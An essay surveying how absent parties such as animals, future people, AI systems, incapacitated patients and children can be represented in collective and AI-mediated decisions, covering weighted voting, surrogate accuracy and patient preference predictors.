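AI systems might be stakeholders themselves. Hubbard proposed in 2011 that an AI system should have legal standing if it can interact in complex ways, is conscious of itself and can pursue the good of a group. Baum thinks the bar for counting in a collective decision should, if anything, be lower, since counting doesn't require the ability to function in court. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead thinks developers should never build machines that would deserve standing.

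If AI systems did get votes, their numbers would be a problem. A thousand people who share a decision with one AI system would have nearly all the votes, but they would become a minority if somebody made a thousand copies of it. Baum sees a dilemma in which counting every copy could give the copies control, while excluding them because they would win resembles apartheid South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the owner of a data centre could make copies in order to win an election, whereas nobody brought black South Africans into existence for that purpose.

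One solution is to count identical copies as a single voter. But copies change as they have different experiences, and an owner could alter each one slightly, which raises the same difficulty as near-duplicate responses in training data. Designers could instead give all AI systems together a fixed share of the vote, much as each American state has two senators whatever its population. A new copy would then dilute the votes of other AI systems but not the human share, though someone would still have to set the AI share before the vote.

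Baum suggests that values might be easier to measure in AI systems than in people, because an AI system's source code may reveal its values. That suits programs whose rules a person wrote, but a neural network's behaviour depends on up to billions of learned numbers, which LaCroix notes are very hard for people to interpret. Also, if a developer trains a model to hold certain views, every copy with a vote in effect gives the developer an extra vote.

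### The boundary problem

In political theory, the boundary problem is the question of who should belong to a voting group. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) discusses F. G. Whelan's argument that democracy cannot solve this problem. Before a group can vote on who may vote on an issue, it must decide who may take part in that earlier vote, and so on without end.

A popular answer is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Arrhenius illustrates its appeal with an imaginary referendum on nuclear tests. The United States can hold the tests over Nevada, where the fallout would kill and injure only Americans,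 or near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. In a correctly counted referendum with an equal vote for every citizen, Americans choose the border by a large majority, but the people in Mexico who will die from the fallout have no vote.

Arrhenius answers Whelan by treating the all-affected principle as an ideal rather than a procedure. Whether a decision affects someone depends on that person's interests and on what the decision would do to them, so a theory of interests and evidence about consequences can settle the question without a prior vote, which avoids the endless regress. The principle can then be a standard for judging voting systems, even if no real system could draw up a new list of voters for every decision. Baum's practical point still applies, because a designer has to judge who is affected before the system runs and may judge wrongly.

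*Who Should Decide?* (Valentini, 2024) describes two rival principles. The first gives a say to everyone subject to a decision, and the second to people who share national, social or cultural ties. If being subject to a decision means being legally bound by it, the first would leave out Arrhenius's example of Danes who live just across the water from a Swedish nuclear plant. The second would leave out animals and probably AI systems. Valentini concludes that neither the all-affected principle nor the first of these two principles fits every case.

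Tännsjö (2007), in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues against applying the all-affected principle by including everyone possible when the people most affected cannot take part. Including those who are only slightly affected may just bias the result in their favour, so "it might be better to include none".

### A vote on crowding in a barn

Suppose an AI system controls a barn and can keep the hens at high (X), medium (Y) or low (Z) crowding. The farmer and a retailer want cheap eggs, and both rank X first, Y second and Z third. A regulator ranks Y first, X second and Z third. Under the Borda rule, X gets 5 points, Y gets 4 and Z gets none, so the system chooses high crowding.

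LaCroix uses "shareholders" for everyone involved in making, using, regulating or profiting from a system, and expects the most serious misalignment when the people the system affects are not shareholders. By this definition, the shareholders include the farmer, the retailer and the regulator, but not the hens, who spend their lives in the barn.

Now suppose someone casts a ballot for the hens that ranks Z, Y, X. (Whether anyone can know that hens want this is a question for a later section.) The result depends on how much the ballot weighs and who fills it in:

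| Hens' ballot | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 0 | X |
| Z, Y, X with weight 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | X and Y tie |
| Z, Y, X with weight 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | Y |
| Z, Y, X with weight 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 | Y and Z tie |
| Z, Y, X with weight 5 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Z |
| X, Y, Z with weight 1, filled in by the farmer | 7 | 5 | 0 | X |

Y wins whenever the hens' ballot has a weight between 1 and 4, so designers who want a compromise don't need to set the weight precisely. Z wins only above 4, when the hens have more than four-sevenths of the total vote. If the farmer fills in the hens' ballot, the hens would be worse off than with no ballot, because X's lead would grow from one point to two and the record would suggest that the hens agreed.

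Giving the hens standing and fixing their weight doesn't settle how much influence they have, because the same weight has different effects under different voting rules. With a weight of 2.5, Y wins under the Borda rule. Under instant runoff, Y goes out first and X then beats Z by 3 to 2.5. Under plurality voting, Z wins with 2.5 first places against 2 for X and 1 for Y.

All three participants prefer both X and Y to Z, so without a ballot for the hens, any rule that respects unanimity must put Z last. The methods that keep reward models from reversing unanimous preferences would guarantee the hens' worst result here, because they count only the preferences of those who have a ballot. Once the hens have a ballot, unanimity no longer forces Z into last place, although Z stays last under the Borda rule until the ballot's weight reaches 2.5.

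A developer can't tell from how well a reward model fits the data whether a party is missing. The model can match the three participants' comparisons as closely as the developer likes by scoring X 0.69 above Y, which reproduces the two-to-one split, and Z far below both. If the developer adds a hens' ballot of weight 1, the model can match the comparisons exactly by scoring X and Y equally and Z 1.1 below them. More comparisons from the same three people would not reveal the omission, and neither would the usual checks for dishonest or inconsistent answers, because all three answered honestly and consistently.

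If the participants voted on whether to admit the hens, and the farmer and the retailer voted for their own interests, they would refuse by two votes to one, because those two get X if the hens stay out and at best a tie if they come in. Letting the hens vote too would assume that they should be admitted, which is what the vote is meant to decide.

The example also lends some support to Tännsjö's warning. If the farmer and the retailer lost their votes too, the regulator alone would choose Y, which is better for the hens than the outcome of the broader vote that excludes them.

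Voters can also rank only the options on the ballot. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, Miller argues that setting a democracy's boundaries means deciding not only who may vote but also where and to whom its decisions apply and which issues are on the agenda. Here, somebody chose the three levels of crowding, and if the hens would do best with access to a field, or without a barn at all, no ranking of X, Y and Z can express that.

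### How much a ballot should weigh

Giving the hens a weight of 2 breaks anonymity, a standard condition on voting rules. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if two voters swap ballots, so no one can have extra weight. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that AI developers might sometimes drop this condition, for example to give more weight to experienced evaluators.

The farmer knows the most about running the barn, but the hens have the most to gain or lose. Arrhenius observes that if the purpose of a vote is to find a correct answer, the people most likely to find it should vote, whether or not the decision affects them. That would favour the farmer if the question were how much each level of crowding costs. But the vote is about whose interests should give way, and the farmer's expertise gives no special authority on that question, so the farmer can supply the cost figures without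 getting extra votes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power should be proportional to stakes, meaning how much the options differ in their effects on a person's interests, so feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. They accept equal votes in a national election, because citizens' stakes are roughly equal. Where stakes are very unequal, they think equal votes are disrespectful, because people with a great deal to lose then depend on people who are hardly affected. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, which criticizes the principle in its title, similarly argues that if people's right to take part comes from having interests, it isn't obvious why the right should be equal.

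When some voters have much more at stake than others, giving everyone an equal vote can lead to the outcome with far less total utility. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, imagine a referendum on taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Ten per cent of residents are renters who might lose their homes without new housing, and each would gain 100 units of utility from the plan. The other 90 per cent are homeowners, who would each gain 1 unit if it were rejected. For every 100 residents, the plan would produce 1,000 units of utility and its rejection only 90, but the plan loses by 90 votes to 10. If each vote counts in proportion to the voter's stake, the plan wins by 1,000 to 90.

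Flanigan and colleagues prove that this kind of weighting can limit distortion, a rule's worst-case loss of welfare. Without information about stakes, there is no limit on the distortion of a rule that doesn't use chance. If plurality votes are weighted by stakes, the distortion is at most the number of options, which would be 3 for the barn. No other rule without chance has a lower limit, and weighting doesn't improve the limit for most of them. Rough estimates of stakes still help, because errors raise the limit only in proportion to their size.

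Brighouse and Fleurbaey have a stronger result, which needs more information. Suppose these numbers measure how well each option serves each party's interests:

| Party | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Retailer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Regulator | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Hens | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 12 | 8 |

The parties vote on two options at a time, and each party's vote is weighted by how much the two options differ for that party. Between X and Y, the farmer and the retailer each cast 1 vote for X, while the regulator casts 1 for Y and the hens cast 4, so Y wins 5 to 2. Y also beats Z by 6 to 2, and X beats Z by 7 to 6. The resulting order is Y, X, Z, which matches the order of the totals. The two orders always match because each margin equals the difference between two totals, and for the same reason majority cycles cannot occur. Under the theorem, designers can also give priority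 to the worst off by making each extra unit count for less the better off a party already is.

The hens' favourite option comes last in this example even though their interests count in full. Standing means that a party's interests are considered, but it doesn't let the party veto the outcome.

Plurality voting with stakes as weights does worse on the same numbers. If a party's stake is the gap between its best and worst options, the farmer has 4 votes, the retailer and the regulator have 2 each, and the hens have 6. X and Z tie with 6 first-place votes each, while Y, which has the highest total, gets only 2. The limit Flanigan and colleagues prove bounds the worst case but doesn't ensure a good choice every time.

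The hens' row is hard to fill in. Anyone who could state the hens' interests on the same scale as the farmer's could add up the totals without a vote. Flanigan and colleagues reply that a stake is one rough number for each voter, so it is easier to estimate than a full set of utilities. That seems right, but choosing even a rough number can involve a large decision. The table, for example, treats the flock as a single party. If the barn holds 10,000 hens and each one counts separately with the same interests, Z wins easily.

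Baum finds no satisfactory rule for such cases. Giving each individual one vote makes little sense for bacteria, if they have standing at all. If animals count for less than people because their minds are less sophisticated, then people should count for less than any being with a more sophisticated mind, which might include future AI systems.

Some schemes let voters reveal their own stakes. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby describe a proposal by Goodin and Tanasoca that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Flanigan and colleagues study a similar method, in which people show what matters to them by how they allocate their votes. This method cannot help a party that is unable to vote, since someone else would have to allocate its votes.

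Weighted votes can also go wrong when a representative casts them. *The Perversity of Weighted Voting* criticizes systems that weight representatives' votes by the populations they represent, because they violate intuitive conditions on voting, including one about participation. For example, suppose a district of 100 people favours a policy by 60 to 40, and its representative casts 100 votes for it. If ten more opponents move in, the district still favours the policy by 60 to 50, so the representative now casts 110 votes for it, and the newcomers have added ten votes to the side they oppose. In the barn, if the farmer votes on the hens' behalf and that vote is weighted by the number of hens, every extra hen gives the farmer more votes for crowding.

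### Whether participants will speak for the absent party

One could argue that the hens don't need a ballot because participants who care about them will take their interests into account. To test this with the table of interests, suppose each participant adds some fraction of the hens' score to their own. With a fraction of 0.1, the farmer values X at 5 and Y at 4.4, the retailer values them at 3 and 2.4, nobody's ranking changes, and X still wins. With 0.3, the farmer's values become 5 and 5.2, the retailer's become 3 and 3.2, and all three participants put Y first. So fairly modest concern is enough to produce the option with the highest total, if enough participants share it.

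One voter's strong concern for the hens may not change the result. If the regulator sets aside their own ranking and votes Z, Y, X on the hens' behalf, X gets 4 points, Y gets 3 and Z gets 2, so X wins by the same margin as before. The regulator has only one ballot, and using it for the hens takes a first-place vote away from Y. A separate ballot for the hens would have produced a tie.

People probably care more about some absent parties than others. Parents usually care a great deal about their children, which is why Baum worries less about children than about future generations. The public constitution that Huang and colleagues collected is less encouraging because it leaves out animals and future people.

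The absent party also has no control over what people concerned for it do in its name. Tännsjö objects to parliamentary seats for future generations because those generations could never hold their representatives responsible. Similarly, hens can't dismiss a farmer who votes to keep them in crowded conditions.

### WeBuildAI and the people who ate the food

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried a vote of this kind at 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organizations such as food pantries and shelters. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend which organization should get each donation. Short drives suit the volunteers, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the nearest recipients tend to be there too.

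Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and a model learned their priorities from the answers. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and five of the 15 who completed the study preferred those to the learned model. For every donation, the participants' models rank the eligible organizations and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A staff member then chooses from the top twelve.

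Nearly all the participants wanted unequal weights. Lee and colleagues averaged the weights they proposed and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Participants | Share of the vote | Share per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organizations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |
| People who ate the food | 0 | 0% | – |

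One staff member therefore counted about five times as much as one recipient organization. Participants gave staff the most weight because staff run the service and know it best, and gave donors little because donors are no longer involved once the food leaves their premises. Weights based on stakes, rather than on knowledge and responsibility, would have looked quite different, since missing a meal is worse than driving farther.

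Lee and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the people who ate the food. The study asked about how the service operates, which these clients generally knew nothing about, because the organizations don't tell them where the food comes from. The charity also had no contact details for them, to protect their privacy. Staff at the recipient organizations represented them instead. Those staff know their clients, but they also have their own organizations to run. (One of the eight worked at an animal shelter, whose residents could not have voted in any case.)

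Unlike the hens, most of the clients could have answered questions. Boulder Food Rescue's *BFR Participation Framework* (2019) describes clients of a similar charity who give feedback, volunteer and make decisions about its programmes. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reports that finding and engaging all the relevant groups is still a practical challenge for AI projects. Lee and colleagues said they would look for ways to include clients in future.

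The clients may have benefited all the same. Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those the staff had made:

| Measure | Staff's choices | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations to the half of organizations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

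This supports the reply that participants will speak for an absent party. All the participants favoured organizations in poorer areas, although none voted as a client. But the case is favourable to that reply, because the participants were already helping a charity that feeds people, whereas a farmer and a retailer are in business to sell eggs. The study also compared the algorithm with busy staff who often chose recipients for convenience, and it doesn't show what the algorithm would have done with clients' ballots included.

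Some evidence suggests that such ballots might have made a difference. The staff, who held nearly half the vote, gave much more weight to travel time and to how long an organization had waited for a donation than to other factors. The other groups gave roughly equal weight to every factor except the organization's size. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little its staff's models weighted poverty, income and access to food.

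The clients did have some influence on which factors the comparisons used, because the factors came from earlier interviews by Lee, Kim and Lizarondo with people involved in the service, including some clients. But the researchers kept only factors that people mentioned often and for which reliable data existed. If clients cared most about whether they could cook what arrived, no participant's model could have included that.

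## Patients and children: proxies and predicted preferences

The people who ate the rescued food could have answered questions if the researchers had been able to reach them, but an unconscious patient or a baby cannot, so a proxy has to answer for them. Families and doctors have always had to do this for patients, and researchers have measured how often they answer correctly.

Many people need someone else to make decisions about their care at the end of life. I.M. Matters (2010), a newsletter for doctors, reports a study of 3,746 people aged 60 or over who died between 2000 and 2006. Of these, 42.5 per cent needed a decision about their care at the end of their lives, and 70.3 per cent of that group could no longer make it themselves, which is about three in ten of everyone in the study.

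### Three ways to fill in a missing ballot

Medicine has three main ways of deciding for adults who can no longer decide for themselves. An advance directive is a written statement of the treatment a person would want, made while they can still choose. Under substituted judgement, a proxy tries to decide as the patient would have. Under the best-interests standard, the proxy chooses what is best for the patient. The Technical University of Munich's *AI help in predicting the patient's will?* (2025) puts them in that order. Doctors first look for a living will, then relatives or legal representatives work out the patient's presumed wishes, and if an emergency leaves no time for that, doctors act in the patient's best interests.

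The three can produce different ballots. Suppose a retired teacher has had a severe stroke and now has pneumonia. She can't speak or follow a conversation, but she smiles at music and doesn't seem to be in pain. Doctors could give her antibiotics and a ventilator (V), antibiotics alone (A), or only comfort care (C). Eight years ago she signed a form refusing ventilators, and she often told friends she wouldn't want to live if she couldn't talk to people.

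| Standard | Evidence | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Advance directive | The form she signed | V last, no order between A and C |
| Substituted judgement | What she told her friends | C, A, V |
| Best interests | Her life as it is now | A, C, V |

The directive comes closest to a real ballot because she filled it in herself. But she had to guess which options she would one day face, and she didn't think of antibiotics. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the debate, notes that directives often don't fit the patient's situation and that most people never write one.

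Doctors can persuade more people to write an advance directive. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that, across 11 randomised trials, such efforts quadrupled the odds that people would write one. They worked best when somebody explained directives in person over several sessions. It is less clear that patients benefit. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead affects decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Preferences about end-of-life care also change unpredictably in about 30 per cent of patients, according to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*.

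The best-interests standard avoids guessing what the teacher would have said, but it requires a view about what makes a life good. A doctor who thinks that enjoying music is enough would rank A first, while another might think that a life without conversation has lost most of its value for someone like her, and rank C first. The second doctor is using the teacher's old values to judge her present interests, so the two standards overlap in practice.

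### How well people know each other's wishes

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and two colleagues, found that proxies, called "surrogates" in medicine, correctly predicted the patient's choice 68 per cent of the time. This is the usual figure for proxies' accuracy. The review combined 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, 151 imaginary scenarios and 19,526 paired answers.

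*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes how studies test whether proxies can predict patients' wishes. Patients who can still decide read a scenario, such as one in which a stroke has left them in a coma on a breathing machine and they are unlikely to wake up, and say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. The proxy, questioned separately, predicts their answer.

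Allowing for error, the 68 per cent figure could be anywhere from 63 to 72 per cent. Accuracy was 79 per cent for scenarios about the patient's current health but only 58 per cent for scenarios involving dementia, where proxies are needed most. Proxies whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing treatment with the patient beforehand did not improve accuracy either. Several studies found doctors less accurate than relatives. Proxies may be less accurate in real decisions, because a relative at a bedside is frightened and tired and has to take in complicated medical facts.

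*I Wish I Knew*, a later study of older couples, cites evidence that discussion makes proxies less likely to answer "I don't know" but, surprisingly, doesn't make their answers more accurate. Perhaps people talk in general terms ("no heroics") that don't settle a particular case.

Proxies also tend to assume that other people share their preferences. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, asked 153 people in relationships to make imaginary end-of-life decisions for themselves and for their partner, and to predict what their partner would choose. Participants mostly predicted that their partner would choose as they did. *Research Advance Directives* cites an older study in which 62.5 per cent of proxies made judgements that reflected their own wishes and not the patient's. This needn't be selfish, as *A mixed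 methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that proxies believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely set their own aside.

If a daughter votes for both herself and her father, and assumes he wants what she wants, she effectively votes twice. Even without this bias, proxies' mistakes greatly reduce the patients' influence. Suppose 100 patients all want the same thing and each has a proxy who casts one vote for them. If the proxies are 68 per cent accurate, about 68 vote for it and 32 against, which leaves a margin of 36 votes instead of 100.

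### Asking more than one proxy

An obvious remedy is to ask several relatives and follow the majority. If three proxies are each right 68 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.68³, or 31 per cent. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.68² × 0.32, or 44 per cent. The majority is therefore right 76 per cent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy:

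| Accuracy of each proxy | Majority of three, independent errors | Majority of five, independent errors | Any number with identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79% (current health) | 89% | 93% | 79% |
| 68% (overall) | 76% | 81% | 68% |
| 58% (dementia) | 62% | 65% | 58% |
| 40% (a patient with unusual wishes) | 35% | 32% | 40% |

Relatives' errors are unlikely to be independent. Three siblings may have the same upbringing and religion, and may all remember the same remark their mother made at a funeral. If they all rely on that remark half the time and judge independently otherwise, the majority is right 72 per cent of the time, which is four percentage points more often than one sibling alone.

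The last row is more worrying, because when each relative is more likely to be wrong than right, adding relatives makes the result worse. The 68 per cent is an average over patients, and some want things their families would never guess. Such a patient would do better with one friend who knows them well than with a vote of the whole family.

### Predicting wishes from statistics

Shalowitz and colleagues asked whether a computer could do as well as a relative without knowing the patient at all. They built a very simple rule from surveys of Americans. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1 per cent chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise predicts refusal. (In one national survey of 1,311 adults, 75 per cent would not have wanted to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.)

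In scenarios from the earlier studies that had enough detail to apply the rule, it matched patients' choices 78.5 per cent of the time, and relatives matched them 78.4 per cent of the time. Both did better than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes proxies as no more reliable than chance. The 2006 review doesn't support that if "chance" means tossing a coin, but this comparison comes close to supporting a more useful version of the claim, that relatives predicted patients' choices in these scenarios no better than a rule based on what most Americans want.

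The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a fuller version, the patient preference predictor. The software would use large surveys to link people's treatment choices to traits such as age, sex, religion and education, then estimate what a patient with those traits would want. If 90 per cent of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced dementia, that is evidence that the patient would too.

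*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* sets out critics' complaint that a decision about someone's body should follow that person's own values, not the habits of people of the same race, age or income. Demographic traits can also mislead. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, and *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes this partly to historical mistrust and partly to different preferences. A model that learns from past orders can't separate mistrust from preference, so it might treat a family's distrust of a hospital as a patient's wish for aggressive treatment.

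The first predictor based on machine learning appeared in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), by Georg Starke and colleagues. They used survey data on 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used the kind of data found in medical records, and a third added information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent accuracy on people outside its training data.

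This is better evidence than the 2007 comparison, because the models and the partners were tested on the same question about the same people. But 70 per cent accuracy on a yes-or-no question isn't impressive if most people give the same answer. If 65 per cent of a population wants CPR, a model that always predicts "yes" is right 65 per cent of the time and wrong about everyone who would refuse.

### A model of one person

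Earp and colleagues propose a personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, in response to the complaint about group statistics. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from or about one patient, such as emails, medical records, interviews and questionnaires. Doctors could then ask it what the patient would want. Its answer might cite a 1990 email the patient sent to someone whose father could not communicate after a stroke. In it, the patient wrote that he was sad about the father's condition and would never want to be kept alive like that. The patient's children could check whether the email exists and decide how much it matters.

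In April 2026, Earp and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. They were encouraged by a study of 1,052 people, in which language models used two-hour interviews to predict participants' answers to a social survey with about 85 per cent accuracy. That figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later, so it isn't comparable with the 68 per cent for relatives. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, a score of 85 per cent means that the model gets 68 per cent right.

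Peng, Brucks and colleagues (2026), in *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, ran a larger and more discouraging test. They gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and economic choices. They then ran 19 new studies on subjects such as politics, privacy and shopping, and compared 1,784 people with their digital twins. Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer came to the person's on the scale used, so random answers already score 0.629. The correlation measures whether the twins captured differences between people, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none:

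| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A model given hours of personal data was no more accurate than one given 14 facts such as age, religion and income. It was slightly better at telling people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.20. The two studies disagree partly because the interview study computed correlations across questions for each person, so a model scores well if it predicts which opinions are popular. A hospital needs a model that can predict which of two 80-year-olds wants the ventilator, and Peng and colleagues' measure is closer to testing that.

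None of their questions concerned medical treatment, and a model trained on what a patient wrote about illness might do much better than one trained on personality tests. But this needs testing, and the medical evidence is thin. *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports that GPT-4 predicted average patient choices with about 70 per cent accuracy, and treats individual differences as an open question. The study tested individual differences on synthetic patients whose answers came from a statistical model.

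Testing these predictions on real patients is hard because most patients can never confirm them. *Should an AI copy of you help decide* describes a researcher, Ahmad, who is developing such models with data from the Harborview hospital. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and recovers enough to answer. He hopes the predictions will be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as relatives are. Patients who recover have more reason to be glad of the treatment than those who don't, so a model that always recommends treatment could look accurate.

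A model used across a whole hospital also repeats the same errors from patient to patient, whereas families err in different directions, some guessing too much treatment and others too little. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 25 doctors and 12 language models 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option. Yet when asked about each case ten times, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82 per cent of the cases. The models were answering as doctors, not predicting what patients would want, but if a personalised model has little information about its patients and falls back on its general training, it will apply the same priorities to all of them.

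### Agents that defend a patient's wishes

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), people trained an AI proxy for themselves. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, took part in four workshops. Each listed the activities and goals that mattered to them and rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having weeks to live and relatives who disagreed, and decided whether they would want CPR. After deciding, they saw what the proxy, which ran on GPT-4o, recommended and why. Their feedback went into the proxy's instructions for the next round.

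Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7 per cent). But in nine of those cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant changed their mind. The agent's recommendation matched the original choice in 56 cases (75 per cent). Predicting the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched it in 53.

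The nine reversals could be good or bad. Someone who has never thought about CPR may understand their own values better after reading a careful argument, but they may also give in to fluent text. One participant thought the agent was too agreeable to be much help. Either way, a patient who has lost capacity can't be persuaded or object, so the 75 per cent figure is the better guide to how well the agent would do as a proxy.

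The participants' reasons for wanting such an agent were more informative than its score. Several wanted it to defend their wishes against their families. One said it might be better than relatives who want you to live whatever happens, and another thought the decisions she had made with a clear mind should override her family's emotions. A man recalled that his mother had asked for a quiet death but didn't get one, because in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing.

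One participant, a woman whose husband had died, chose CPR in most scenarios even though she didn't expect it to work, because she wanted her children to know that everybody had tried. Her choices already take her children's interests into account, so an agent that assumed a family's interests conflict with the patient's would misrepresent her. Other participants wanted a doctor or relative to make the final decision, and one thought the decision was too painful to leave to software.

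Sim and colleagues favour a role between adviser and legal proxy, in which the agent repeats and argues for what the person said earlier but doesn't make the decision. That seems sensible for people like the man's mother, since a recording of her request might have been enough. It would help less when the record is unclear. In Singapore, neither a care plan nor an appointed proxy binds doctors on resuscitation. Doctors have to consider the patient's best interests, so they could decide against the patient's earlier wishes even if the agent represented them perfectly.

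### Children

Substituted judgement cannot be used for a small child, who has never had settled adult wishes. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) explains that doctors and parents therefore decide by the child's best interests, and that parents usually may not make choices likely to cause serious harm. As children grow, their own views count for more. Teenagers who understand a decision well enough may make it themselves, though courts have sometimes overruled those who refused life-saving treatment.

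Wilkinson and colleagues ask whether a model could instead predict what the child will want as an adult. They base their main example on a British case from 2008. Hannah, aged 12, needs a heart transplant because earlier cancer treatment damaged her heart, and she will probably die within months without one. She refuses it and insists that she won't change her mind. The real Hannah did change her mind, had the transplant, and at 18 said she was glad.

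Even a correct prediction may not justify operating at once. Being free to refuse may have helped her to reconsider, and she might have resented a forced operation for years. The evidence is also biased, because interviews with adults who faced such decisions as children include only survivors. Children who have a transplant can grow up to approve of it, but a child who dies without one can't later approve of the choice or regret it.

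Decisions can also create the preferences that seem to justify them. A deaf child who gets a hearing implant may grow up glad to hear, while the same child, raised without one among people who sign, may grow up glad to be deaf. Even a model that predicted both adults' preferences perfectly would not help the parents choose, because each adult would prefer the choice made for them. Other choices may lead to regret whichever option the parents pick.

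Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that predictions can't support substituted judgement for children as they do for adults, but may help in judging a child's best interests. They think prediction is most promising for children who can't yet decide for themselves but one day will. They recommend against it for children who will never be able to decide, because no one could check the predictions and the child will not become an autonomous person whose choices they could respect.

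Two papers from 2026 describe how easily children are left out of decisions about AI systems that observe them. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no new data, discusses hospitals that record the resuscitation of children so that AI systems can document procedures and assess the team. The same recording may be used for the child's medical notes, staff training and the development of new software. Parents can't give meaningful consent to these uses while they are watching doctors try to save their child's life.

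De Masi and colleagues suggest that the hospital start recording on its own authority and contact the family within 48 hours. Parents would then allow or refuse each use separately, and the most restrictive setting would apply until they decided. In voting terms, this replaces one vote on a package with a vote on each part. This is a clear improvement because the child has a direct interest in accurate notes but gains little from training a company's software. But the parents still cast every vote, and the footage may exist long after the child is old enough to mind. The hospital could ask again when the child turns 16 or 18 and can answer for themselves.

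In *More Than 1v1*, Shi and Choo (2026) studied a system that analyses home videos of parents playing with children under three. Five families supplied videos, and three speech therapists reviewed the system's descriptions of where each child looked, what sounds they made and what they did. The therapists recognised the format but thought labels such as "Poor" could hurt parents who saw them without explanation. They had the researchers soften the wording and turn clinical goals into everyday suggestions. The parents found some of the results accurate but "textbook-like", and wanted advice that fitted their child's temperament and mood.

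Shi and Choo propose three layers: an analysis that experts can check, a version that experts have adapted for parents, and adjustments by each family within limits the experts set. Experts and parents can therefore correct the system, but the child, whose behaviour supplies all the data, cannot. Shi and Choo point out that softening the wording too much could hide a real problem and delay treatment. Parents would worry less, but the child would get help later. A simple safeguard would be for the system to tell parents plainly about any sign of serious delay, however upsetting, and keep the gentler wording for everything else.

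### When a prediction stands in for a choice

A deeper objection to preference predictors is that even a correct prediction is not a choice made by the patient. If a friend correctly guesses how you would vote and casts your ballot for you, you have still lost your vote. People who choose for themselves also take responsibility for the choice and have the chance to reconsider it. The teacher who told her friends she wouldn't want to live without conversation might have felt differently once she could no longer converse.

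Earp and colleagues reply that nobody can offer the unconscious patient a choice. A relative using substituted judgement also makes a prediction, often a poor one, and some patients have no relative to ask. This is a good reply to anyone who accepts substituted judgement from families, but it has less force against someone who thinks families should decide because they love the patient and will live with the result. Shalowitz and colleagues ask whether what gets decided matters more than who decides it, which nobody can answer from accuracy figures.

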